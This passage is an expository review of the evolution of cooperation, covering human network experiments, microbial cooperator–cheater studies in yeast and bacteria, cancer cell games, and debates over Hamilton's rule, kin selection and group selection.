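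The other three rules don't use neighbours' payoffs, and under them the network made little difference. Players who copied a random neighbour kept cooperation near its starting level on average. Players who adjusted towards the best reply ended up defecting everywhere when the dilemma was strict. Players who repeated whatever had met their own expectations cooperated 30% to 40% of the time on every network, provided they expected a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. People cooperate at about this rate. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* reaches a similar conclusion theoretically for rules in which players evaluate only their own payoffs.

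The lack of a network effect does not show that people ignore payoffs, however, because the effect also disappears when people copy better-paid neighbours but explore a great deal. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) fitted three rules to the choices of Traulsen's 400 students: "copy the best" with random exploration, a rule that makes people more likely to copy a better-paid neighbour, and moody conditional cooperation. In simulations, none of the three gave the grid an advantage over shuffled neighbours, even in much larger populations.

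Data of this kind can hardly distinguish the explanations. Defection was almost always the action with the highest payoff in a student's neighbourhood, so a student who defected for any reason seemed to be copying the most successful neighbour. Students in this experiment were more likely to switch when the payoff difference was larger, whereas in Aragón payoff differences did not predict what pupils did next.

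### A test of the rule

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, proposed that fixed networks had failed to support cooperation because the benefit was too small for the number of neighbours. If the reason were instead that people explore too much or ignore payoffs, no fixed network should help them, however large the benefit.

The experiment tested this on rings, with each participant next to one, two or three others on either side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour (c), and each neighbour received b points, with b set at 20, 40 or 60. With two neighbours and b = 60, for example, a cooperator gave up 20 points in total and each neighbour received 60, so b/c was 60/10 = 6.

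The first experiment used these values, with 109 Yale students playing 50 rounds in groups of about eight. In seven sessions everyone kept their place on the ring, and in six the experimenters shuffled the places every round. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed ring, with no significant trend, but declined in the shuffled groups. The difference was significant in the second half of the game (p = 0.039).

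The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and tested all nine combinations of b/c and k, with four sessions of about 24 people per combination. The condition b/c > k holds in three of those combinations.

| | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 2 | equal | not met | not met |
| b/c = 4 | met | equal | not met |
| b/c = 6 | met | met | equal |

In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation dropped a little at first and then held steady over the second half of the 15 rounds. In the other six, it kept falling. In the final round, people cooperated significantly more when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal, and they cooperated no more when the two were equal than when b/c was less than k.

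A higher b/c could by itself make people more generous, but the difference remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for it. They also ran shuffled versions of the three successful combinations, and cooperation declined in these. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with agents run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the fixed ring did not stabilise their cooperation as it had people's.

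The mechanism appeared to match the theory. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators soon had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. Otherwise, cooperators did not gain this advantage in neighbours, and defectors earned more.

Cooperators also explored less when the condition held. Those surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when it held and 14.1% when it did not, while defectors surrounded by defectors switched about 16% to 17% of the time in both cases. Exploration raises the b/c that cooperation needs. At a rate of 5.1%, b/c must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, and all three successful combinations exceed these thresholds. Rand and colleagues suggest that Traulsen's students explored so much because they had correctly judged that cooperation would not be profitable in their game.

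The nine combinations do not determine the exact threshold. The ratio b/c was 1.5, 2 or 3 times k in the three successful combinations and at most k in the others, so any threshold between k and 1.5k would fit. In two of the successes, b/c also exactly equalled k + 2, the stricter threshold that theory gives for people who weigh their own strategy's success along with their neighbours'.

### Did the earlier experiments miss the condition?

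Most of them did. Some earlier games cannot be written as a donation game, so for these (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S) replaces b/c. With the Spanish payoffs, this ratio is 17/3, or 5.67. The table includes Cassar's experiment and one by Kirchkamp and Nagel, which Rand and colleagues also discuss.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours k | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no |
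| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, sparse networks | 5 | 4 | yes |

The fixed-network versions of the 2011 and 2012 experiments with changeable ties also failed to sustain cooperation. In several of these studies, including the one by Suri and Watts, players did not see their neighbours' earnings, so they could not copy the more successful ones.

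The threshold is higher in small groups, which strengthens the argument. For 16 players with four neighbours each, Chen's exact formula gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 7, more than twice the ratio in Traulsen's experiment. For Rand's rings of 24 people with four neighbours each, it gives 5.5, just below the ratio of 6 that sustained cooperation. However, these thresholds assume weak selection, and Traulsen and colleagues found that payoffs influenced their students too strongly for such results to be applied with confidence.

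Some experiments met the condition and still failed to sustain cooperation. Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants how the payoffs worked, so people had to learn by trial and error. Rand and colleagues argue that this much exploration would undo the effect of a network, which is plausible given the exploration thresholds above.

Their answer to the experiment in Aragón is weaker. They object that it had only one session per network, which gives two independent observations, and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. But the grid had 625 people, and pupils in distant parts of it could affect one another only through long chains of neighbours. Suri and Watts found that influence on contributions barely reached beyond direct neighbours, so the session contains a good deal more evidence than a single ring of 24 would. The ratio of 5.67 was also well above the threshold of 4.04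 for a grid of that size.

Game length supports the same conclusion. Rand's online games lasted 15 rounds, while cooperation took about 25 rounds to settle in Madrid and was still declining slowly after 51 in Aragón. Such a slow decline would be hard to detect between rounds 8 and 15. The Yale experiment lasted 50 rounds but covered only the case of two neighbours and the highest ratio. The evidence that the rule works for people with four neighbours therefore comes from four short sessions with about 100 participants in all, while the rule failed in a long game with 625 pupils.

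### Repetition as a rival explanation

Shuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators, but it also prevents people from rewarding or punishing the neighbours they have just played with. Cooperation on a fixed ring could therefore come from direct reciprocity alone, without the clustering that network theory describes, because a person with two neighbours on a ring is close to playing two repeated games side by side.

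Rand and colleagues reply that people also met the same neighbours repeatedly in the six combinations where cooperation declined, and in the earlier experiments. Repetition alone was evidently not enough, but reciprocity may still have played a part, because it also works less well with more neighbours and smaller benefits. Participants had to treat all their neighbours alike, so withdrawing help from a defector also hurt the cooperators, as it does in a public goods game.

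Rand and colleagues point out that the condition b/c > k also has a natural meaning for reciprocators. A cooperator pays ck and gets b from each cooperating neighbour, so if b is greater than ck, a single cooperating neighbour is enough to leave the cooperator better off than if everyone defected. With four neighbours and c = 1, one is enough when b = 6, but three are needed when b = 2. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then follow the rule without copying anybody.

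Evidence on whether moody conditional cooperation is a form of reciprocity is mixed. In Madrid, people who had just cooperated reversed their response to cooperative neighbours when the experimenters shuffled positions, which is consistent with reciprocity. Traulsen's students showed the same moody pattern with fixed and shuffled neighbours. The Madrid students had played both versions and could notice the difference, while each of Traulsen's groups played only one.

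### Learning by trial and error

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) presents a model meant to account for both the failures and the successes. A player who reconsiders either copies a neighbour, with successful neighbours more likely to be copied, or experiments. An experimenting player switches to the opposite strategy for a number of steps, then keeps whichever strategy had the higher payoff.

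Defecting always gives a higher payoff at first, so players who judge a strategy quickly learn to defect. If they try each strategy for longer, their neighbours have time to react. Some copy a successful cooperator, who then receives more help, while a defector's neighbours tend to become defectors. Patient players can therefore learn that cooperating gives a higher payoff in the long run. Cooperation nearly vanishes when players are impatient, but as the trials get longer, the benefit needed for cooperation falls towards the familiar threshold b/c = k. If players also experiment less when they are doing well, the threshold can drop below k/2.

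This explains why exploration in Rand's experiment depended on the payoffs. When b/c is above k, copying spreads cooperation, so a cooperator who tries defecting soon finds the neighbourhood getting worse and returns to cooperating. It also gives a reason for the moody pattern, since having many cooperating neighbours is evidence to a cooperator that cooperation works and to a defector that defection has done no harm.

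The match with the experiments is looser than Hou and colleagues suggest. They compare general patterns and do not fit the model to individual choices. They also treat Traulsen's and Rand's experiments as similar games that both met the condition b/c > k, and use their model to explain why the outcomes differed. But Traulsen's students had a ratio of 3 and four neighbours, which does not meet the condition, so the original rule already predicts the difference. Those students also did not clearly explore more in one direction than the other. The 28% for cooperators comes from only 45 cases, and its margin of 7 points includes the 25% for defectors. The result in Aragón, where the condition held and cooperation still fell, would be a harder test for the model.

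## Yeast and bacteria: social dilemmas under natural selection

Nobody knows exactly how people in an experiment choose their next move, and the theory's predictions depend on it. With microbes there is less doubt. A cell inherits its strategy, its payoff is the number of descendants it leaves, and a new generation takes a few hours at most. An experimenter can turn a cooperator into a defector by disabling a gene, mix the two types and count them again dozens of generations later. (Biologists usually call the defectors cheaters.)

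### Sugar that leaks away

Baker's yeast prefers the simple sugars glucose and fructose. To live on sucrose, a cell makes the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose into these two sugars near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it frees, and the rest diffuses away to its neighbours. Making the enzyme reduces a cell's growth by about 2.5%.

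In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed ordinary yeast, the cooperators, with a strain that makes no invertase. They started well-mixed cultures at many different proportions and tracked how the proportions changed. Under most conditions, cooperators declined where they started out common and increased where they started out rare, so the cultures approached the same stable mixture. This pattern is characteristic of the snowdrift game, in which the rarer type does better.

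A private share of 1% of the sugar can outweigh the 2.5% reduction in growth from making invertase, because growth rises steeply with the first traces of sugar and then levels off. In a hypothetical example, a population of cooperators frees 1 unit of sugar, growth equals the available sugar raised to the power 0.15, and making invertase reduces growth by 0.025.

| Growth of a single | among cooperators | among defectors |
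|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.975 | 0.476 |
| Defector | 0.998 | 0 |

A lone cooperator among defectors has only 0.01 units of sugar, but this is enough for half the maximum growth. If growth were proportional to sugar, the 0.01 units a cooperator keeps would always be worth less than the cost of cooperating, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. With the curved relationship between sugar and growth, the two types grow equally fast when about 3% of the cells cooperate. Defectors still reduce growth considerably, to about 0.60, compared with 0.975 if all cells cooperated.

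Gore and colleagues could change the outcome by raising the cost of cooperation or adding glucose. In the example, if the medium already contains 0.05 units of glucose, the private share adds at most 0.018 to a cooperator's growth, and defectors take over. Ordinary yeast cells also make less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they cooperate mainly when surrounded by defectors, which is the best reply in a snowdrift game.

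Hauert and Doebeli's simulations suggested that living on a grid often hurts cooperators in this game. But *Games microbes play*, a conference abstract on the same yeast experiments, reports that spatial structure always helped cooperators. The simulated result depended on the copying rule, so it was not a safe prediction for a living organism.

The 1% private share can also change. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew the two types of yeast together for about 200 generations, and cooperators became more common. In every parallel line, the cooperators had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably let them keep more of the sugar. In the example above, doubling the private share to 2% raises the stable share of cooperators from about 3% to 7%.

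Yeast populations may also do better with some defectors than with none. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found conditions under which a mixed population does better than cooperators alone. Under those conditions, defectors do not harm the population when they first spread, and the term social dilemma applies only if they spread far enough to do so.

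### Iron and the scale of competition

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, often lives where iron is scarce. It releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron and that other cells can then take up. Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling studied this in 2004 with a strain that makes the main siderophore, pyoverdin, and a mutant that does not. Pyoverdin is green, so they could tell the two apart by the colour of their colonies.

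They first checked that the two strains faced a dilemma. Mutants outgrew producers when iron was plentiful, so making pyoverdin slows growth. When iron was scarce, cultures with producers reached higher densities than cultures without them, and mutants grew better alongside producers than alone.

For the main experiment, they divided each population among 12 tubes, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors overall, and varied relatedness and the scale of competition independently. Each tube started from either a single clone, so that all its cells were close relatives, or two clones. After 24 hours of growth, they either pooled all the tubes and picked colonies at random, or took the same number of colonies from each tube. Pooling makes competition global, because a tube that grows more supplies more of the next generation. Taking equal numbers from each tube makes competition local,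 because a cell gains only by outgrowing the others in its own tube. They ran four populations for each combination over six rounds, or about 42 generations.

| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube | cooperators spread | no significant change |
| Two clones per tube | defectors spread | defectors spread |

In the top right cell, tubes of cooperators grew better than tubes of defectors but left no extra descendants as a result. In the bottom row, defectors benefited from the cooperators beside them. Global competition still helped cooperators there, because some tubes received two cooperating clones by chance and supplied more colonies. Relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94% of the variation in the final share of cooperators.

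Cells that stay close to their relatives also compete with them, and the two effects are rarely as separate in nature as they are in this design. In a later experiment with the same bacterium, limited movement alone did not favour cooperation, because the gain from living among relatives and the loss from competing with them cancelled out. These effects also cancel out under birth-death updating on a network. In the experiment, cooperation did better when the bacteria moved in groups, which kept relatives together while spreading competition more widely.

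Outside the laboratory, defectors also can't exploit every producer. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, found that many soil and pond communities contain bacteria that make little or no pyoverdin but have several types of receptor for taking up pyoverdin made by others. Producers make different types of pyoverdin, however, and a defector can't use a type for which it lacks the receptor.

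### Losing in every group and gaining overall

When a tube holds a single clone, cooperators never have to grow beside defectors. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, created a harder case by engineering two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Cooperators make a signal molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on resistance to an antibiotic in any cell it reaches. Defectors respond to the signal but don't make it.

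Defectors grew faster than cooperators in every mixture with antibiotic, but cultures that started with more cooperators grew larger. As a hypothetical example, defectors might multiply a third more than cooperators within any group, while a group with many cooperators grows three times as much as a group with few.

| | Cooperators, start → end | Defectors, start → end | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
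| Group A | 80 → 720 | 20 → 240 | 80% → 75% |
| Group B | 20 → 60 | 80 → 320 | 20% → 16% |
| Both together | 100 → 780 | 100 → 560 | 50% → 58% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because most cooperators are in the group that grows more. The average cooperator has 7.8 descendants and the average defector 5.6. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it is also why contributors outearned defectors in the optional public goods game. In the experiment, Chuang and colleagues pooled ten cultures with different proportions of cooperators, and the overall share of cooperators rose by 10.5 percentage points on average.

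The gain disappears if the groups no longer differ in their share of cooperators. Suppose we mix the 780 cooperators and 560 defectors and divide them into groups with identical proportions. Defectors then multiply a third more than cooperators in every group, and the share of cooperators falls from 58% to 51% in one round and to 44% in the next. Keeping the original groups apart doesn't help for long either, because the share of cooperators falls within each one.

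Chance can create new differences between groups every round. Chuang and colleagues diluted a culture so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only two or three cells on average. As a result, many wells contained only cooperators or only defectors. The researchers grew the cells without antibiotic and then with it for 12 hours, before pooling the wells and diluting the pool again. After five rounds, cooperators had risen from 10% of the population to more than 95%. The antibiotic phase has to end before the cultures are full, because otherwise groups with few cooperators catch up in size.

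Many species pass through such bottlenecks naturally, for instance when a few cells infect a new host. It is less clear whether bottlenecks favor every kind of cooperation. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026), a study of a bacterium whose cells gather into multicellular groups, notes that earlier experiments usually followed only one or a few social traits in organisms that may have several.

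### A game that changes in the flask

When food runs low, *E. coli* cells stop growing and invest in survival, but some mutants keep growing at the others' expense. Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, found that cultures of such mutants were larger than normal cultures after one day but lost many more living cells over the next three days. They treated the mutants as defectors and inferred the game between the two types from changes in their numbers.

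The method uses the replicator equation. When defectors are rare, almost everyone they meet is a cooperator, so their share grows at a rate of T − R, the temptation minus the reward. For example, if defectors rise from 1% to 1.5% of a culture in a day, T − R is about 0.41 per day. When cooperators are rare, their share shrinks at a rate of P − S, the punishment minus the sucker's payoff. The signs of the two differences determine the best reply to each type, and therefore identify the game.

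Hol and colleagues started shaken flasks with 10% to 90% defectors and followed them for about a week. During the first day, the majority type tended to increase, as in a stag hunt. The game then became a prisoner's dilemma, came close to a snowdrift game on the third and fourth days, and was a prisoner's dilemma again from the fifth day on. Over the week, the cells used up their food and altered the medium, but kept the same strategies. The payoffs are extrapolated because no flask started with less than 10% of either type, but the change in the direction of selection is visible in the raw proportions.

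Cells from the same two strains also grew in microscopic habitats of 85 small chambers joined by corridors. The strains started in equal numbers, and the share of defectors fluctuated around one half throughout the experiments, which lasted up to five and a half days. The same happened in a single long chamber of equal volume, where the cells formed clumps of varying composition without walls to separate them.

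Hol and colleagues conclude that spatial structure allows cooperators to persist, but their estimates are also consistent with a weaker claim. In the chambers, both payoff differences were close to zero, so neither type had a measurable advantage and nothing was pushing the population back towards an even mix. The structure seems to have removed the defectors' advantage, but starting the chambers with 10% or 90% defectors would better test whether coexistence is stable. The result may also be specific to this kind of habitat. *The idiosyncrasy of spatial structure in bacterial competition* notes that laboratory methods of creating spatial structure, such as colonies on agar, subdivided cultures and microscopic chambers, differ in how cells move and disperse.

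### Measuring payoffs

Biologists cannot choose payoffs as theorists do in their models, so they have to infer them from growth. Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues developed a method for this with lung cancer cells. They grew cells sensitive to the drug alectinib together with resistant cells, in many different proportions, and measured the growth rate of each type. *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* describes the method as a remedy for the unmeasured payoffs of earlier cancer models.

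Each type's growth rate changed roughly linearly with the proportion of sensitive cells. The ends of each line give that type's payoffs among sensitive cells and among resistant ones, so the two lines give all four payoffs of a game. The researchers repeated this with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, which are supporting cells found in tumours. According to *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap*, the combination of drug and fibroblasts produced a qualitatively different game. The roadmap calls the result the "effective" game, which includes everything that makes growth depend on the mixture, such as competition for food, whether or not any cell helps another.

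The same data also fit other models. *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?* (2026) reanalysed them with a Lotka–Volterra model, a standard ecological model of how two populations grow and compete. An earlier reanalysis had used a third type of model, and each group concluded that its own model described the cells adequately. The groups agree that the drug slows sensitive cells and does not affect resistant cells grown alone, but they disagree about the mechanism, since in the 2026 model the drug's strength depends on the ratio of the two cell types. A good fit to a payoff table is therefore weak evidence that the cells are playing that game.

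Part of the difficulty is that the replicator equation tracks the proportions of strategies but not population size. In *Which games are growing bacterial populations playing?*, Li, Pietschke and colleagues (2015) point out that classic models assume a constant population size, which microbes often don't have, and they include growth in their model of two bacterial species. Density can also determine whether cooperators and defectors coexist, as *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) reports for a yeast in which the outcome depends on how often cells physically meet.

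Guzelsoy, Elorza and colleagues, in *Cooperative nutrient scavenging is an evolutionary advantage in cancer* (2025), found that tumour cells survive starvation by sharing nutrients. Sebens, Philipp and Adam, in *Cancer cell cooperation* (2025), highlight the role of CNDP2, an enzyme that cuts amino acids from protein fragments, and consider it a promising target for treatment. This sharing resembles that of yeast growing on sucrose, but it is a social dilemma only if cells that don't make the enzyme outgrow their neighbours while using the nutrients those neighbours release.

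Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, count a behaviour as cooperation only if it evolved at least partly because it benefits others. Feeding on another cell's waste does not qualify, and they warn that some published examples of cooperation in tumours may not qualify either. Griffin, West and Buckling's three preliminary checks would separate cooperation from this kind of feeding using only growth measurements. They test whether the behaviour has a cost, whether its benefit is shared, and whether others can successfully exploit it.

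## One explanation or several: assortment, Hamilton's rule and group selection

In 2006 Nowak sorted the ways cooperation can evolve into five mechanisms and gave each a rule for the donation game. Three are repetition, reputation and networks. The fourth, kin selection, favours help between relatives. In the fifth, group selection, groups with many cooperators outgrow the others. In the table, r is the relatedness between relatives, not the multiplication factor of a public good, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

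| Mechanism | Source of the cooperators' advantage | Rule | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatives carry the same gene | b/c > 1/r | relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | the same partners meet again | b/c > 1/w | chance of another round above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | others know a player's reputation | b/c > 1/q | chance of knowing it above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | cooperators form clusters | b/c > k | fewer than three neighbours |
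| Group selection | cooperative groups split more often | b/c > 1 + n/m | n less than twice m |

In *Human cooperation*, Rand and Nowak (2013) define a mechanism as an interaction structure that can lead selection to favour cooperation. This structure includes both how individuals get their payoffs and how they compete to reproduce.

Nowak kept the five mechanisms separate because each changes the payoffs differently. Suppose two siblings with a relatedness of 1/2 play the running example, and each counts half of the other's payoff as its own. Cooperating is then worth 3 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 2.5 and 0. Cooperating is better against either opponent, so even rare cooperators spread. Repetition has a weaker effect, because tit for tat still loses 1 to a constant defector and so spreads only once its frequency passes a threshold.

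Direct and indirect reciprocity are harder to separate. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator loses c(1 − w) per round on average and the defector gains b(1 − w), where w is the probability of another round. Two reciprocators earn b − c each. Replacing w with q, the probability of knowing the other player's reputation, gives the payoffs for indirect reciprocity. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, therefore count four mechanisms in Nowak's list instead of five.

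The list also has no rule for games that players can choose not to join. Nowak doubted that punishment was a separate mechanism, because the models of punishment he knew relied on a mechanism already on the list.

### Counting the help received

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that all such mechanisms work for the same reason: cooperators receive more help than defectors do. Let p_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner helps, and p_D the chance that a defector's partner helps. In the donation game, cooperators earn more when the gap between these chances exceeds c/b, as in the earlier example with 60% and 20%, so the condition is

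b(p_C − p_D) > c.

Contributors to a public good get part of their contribution back, so they need less extra help from partners to earn as much as free riders. In a group of five whose pool triples, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.4 and gains 0.6 from each partner who contributes. Contributors therefore need, on average, two thirds of a contributing partner more than free riders have. Within any mixed group, they have one fewer contributing partner than free riders do, so free riders always earn more there, however productive the pool is.

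The same count works for tit for tat. Suppose a share x of players use it, the rest always defect, and encounters last ten rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player receives 10x acts of help per encounter and a defector receives x, a difference of 9x. The tit-for-tat player gives 10x acts to its own kind and 1 − x to defectors, or 1 + 9x in total. With b = 3 and c = 1, it does better if 27x > 1 + 9x, so x must exceed one eighteenth, the threshold found earlier from the payoff table. Partners meet at random here, so the difference in help received comes entirely from tit-for-tat players no longer helping defectors after the first round.

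Comparing average payoffs correctly predicts which strategy selection favours only if everyone competes with everyone. On a network where each individual has four neighbours, cooperators earn more on average than defectors once b/c exceeds 3, but selection favours them only above 4 under death-birth updating and never under birth-death updating. When competition is local, the calculation must also include the places that one individual's extra offspring take from others.

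### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that selection favours costly help if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. A gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Relatedness is 1/2 between brothers and 1/8 between cousins. In the running example, rb is 1.5 for a sibling and 0.375 for a cousin, and c is 1, so the rule favours helping the sibling but not the cousin. Hamilton's inclusive fitness adds up the effects of an individual's behaviour on everyone's reproduction, weighting each by relatedness.

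Later theorists defined relatedness as a statistic. Each individual scores 1 if it carries the gene and 0 if it doesn't, and relatedness is the covariance between an individual's score and its partner's, divided by the variance of the individual's score. This equals the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner is one. If these chances are 60% and 20%, r is 0.4, whether or not the partners have a common ancestor. For players who always cooperate or always defect, r therefore equals p_C − p_D, and Hamilton's rule is the same condition as Fletcher and Doebeli's.

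They disagree with many kin-selection theorists about which idea is more basic. In their thought experiment, some bacteria carry gene A, others carry gene B, and the rest carry neither. Either gene makes a cell release a useful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs an A carrier with a B carrier, and pairs the remaining cells with each other. Both genes spread, although no carrier ever helps another carrier of the same gene. Hamilton's rule still holds if r is calculated from behaviour instead of genes, which makes r equal to 1, but this r no longer measures kinship.

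Fletcher and Doebeli also attribute part of the dispute to how benefits are counted. Theorists can credit a benefit to the helper, as inclusive fitness does, or to the recipient. Both methods give the same total, so choosing one does not identify a separate cause.

### Neighbours as relatives

On a network, offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours tend to be relatives. (If strategies spread by copying, "relatives" are people who got their strategy from the same source.) Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), calculated the inclusive fitness of a cooperator on networks that look the same from any pair of positions. Under death-birth updating, it is proportional to

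b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2).

With 100 players and four neighbours each, this is 23b − 98c, the same result as we get by counting the steps in which neighbours have different strategies. Under birth-death updating it is −b − c(N − 1), which is negative for any benefit and cost.

The difference depends on who loses when a helped neighbour has more offspring. Under birth-death updating, the losers are that neighbour's neighbours. The helper is one of them, so on average they are more closely related to the helper than the helped neighbour is. Under death-birth updating, the losers are two steps away from the helped neighbour and on average no more closely related to the helper than that neighbour is.

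Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter, in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* (2007), recovered the rules b/c > k and b/c > k + 2 in the same way. They caution that the b and c of the game are not those of Hamilton's rule, whose b and c must include the effects of competition. Grafen, in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, found that neighbours on a ring of N players have a relatedness of (N − 5)/(N + 1), or 0.94 with 100 players. Putting the game's b and c into Hamilton's rule would give a b/c threshold of about 1.06, but the true threshold is 2.04. The rule b/c > k does not mean that neighbours have a relatedness of 1/k, despite its resemblance to b/c > 1/r.

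These calculations measure relatedness relative to the population average. An individual who is positively related to some members must therefore be negatively related to others, and a behavior that harms those others can spread even though it reduces the actor's own fitness. This behavior is spite, which appeared earlier as a negative threshold.

### When relatives compete

Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that competition can cancel the whole benefit of helping relatives. His model has many islands, each with a fixed number of adults, who all breed at the same time and then die. Some offspring migrate, and the rest compete for places at home. The relatedness between two adults on the same island is r.

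- The helper loses c offspring.
- An island mate gains b offspring, which are worth rb to the helper.
- The island has b − c extra offspring, each of which costs the helper r.

The last cost arises when an extra offspring stays at home and takes the place of another home-born one. Multiplying the chance of this by the helper's relatedness to a random home-born offspring gives exactly r, because two adults on an island are related only if both stayed at home. The total is

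−c + rb − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r),

which does not contain b. Help therefore cannot spread, however closely related the islanders are. The cancellation depends on these assumptions and is incomplete if, for example, adults survive to breed again. In their experiment with *Pseudomonas*, Griffin, West and Buckling removed the local competition by pooling the tubes, and cooperators then spread among relatives.

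### Groups that split

Traulsen and Nowak's 2006 model avoids local competition by letting whole groups compete. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches n members, it usually loses one at random, but occasionally it splits in two and another group, chosen at random, dies out. Defectors do better than cooperators within any group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often.

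Because splits are rare, one type takes over each group before the group splits. A lone cooperator's descendants must therefore take over their own group and then all the others. Under weak selection, the cooperators' disadvantage in the first step is proportional to (n − 1)c + b, and their advantage in the second is proportional to (m − 1)(b − c). Cooperation is favoured if the advantage is larger, which gives

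b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2),

or about 1 + n/m when there are many groups. Ten groups of up to ten need a ratio of 2.25, and ten groups of up to 30 need 4.75. Migration raises the threshold because it brings defectors into cooperative groups.

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection methods could produce this result, but Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) then used them to derive it in *Group selection and kin selection*. Between splits, all members of a group descend from one ancestor, so their relatedness is 1. Helping evolves because groups compete across the whole population, so relatives do not displace each other. Lehmann and colleagues got nearly the same threshold from a model in which all adults breed at once and then die, and they concluded that group selection is kin selection under another name.

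*The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* describes an apparent consensus among biologists that inclusive fitness and group selection differ mostly in their mathematics. But in 2014 Matthijs van Veelen and two co-authors published a group-selection model that they said cannot be analysed with inclusive fitness.

Describing selection at two levels can still be useful. In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, for example, defectors spread within groups, yet their appearance can be essential for the long-term survival of cooperators. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) note in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that existing group models let every group compete equally with every other. If groups instead compete mainly with their neighbours, and neighbouring groups are related, this local competition could reduce the benefit of cooperation,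 as it does between individuals.

### A rule that always holds

In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory as a whole. Textbooks had linked the sterile workers of ants, bees and wasps to the unusual way these insects determine sex, which makes sisters share three quarters of their genes. The critics pointed out that termites had never fitted this explanation and that biologists had since found other exceptions, including a beetle. These exceptions count against one application of the theory, not the rule itself, since selection can also favour help between ordinary siblings if b/c exceeds 2. But the critics also wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness is as general as the theory of natural selection.

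Both claims can be right, because the two sides define b and c differently. Take the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 1/4, and suppose that two cooperators who meet each get an extra payoff of 0.5. Cooperation spreads once more than a third of the population cooperates, because cooperators then meet each other often enough for the extra payoff to make up for the cost of cooperating. Hamilton's rule with the game's own b and c wrongly predicts that cooperation always declines, since rb = 0.75 is less than c.

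The defenders instead obtain b and c by linear regression, which fits an individual's number of offspring as a straight-line function of its own score and its partner's. These fitted values change with the population.

| Share of cooperators | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.775 | cooperators decline |
| one third | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no change |
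| close to 1 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | cooperators spread |

The rule is correct in every row, but the cost of helping appears to fall from 0.9 to 0.6 even though the game has not changed. Allen (2025) adds in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that the regression needs the offspring numbers as data, so it cannot predict whether the trait will spread.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that a rule's always being correct is not enough reason to use it. For example, one could ignore partners and fit a single slope between an individual's own trait score and its number of offspring. A positive slope would always mean that the trait spreads, but nobody uses this to explain altruism, because the slope combines the cost of helping with the effect of help received.

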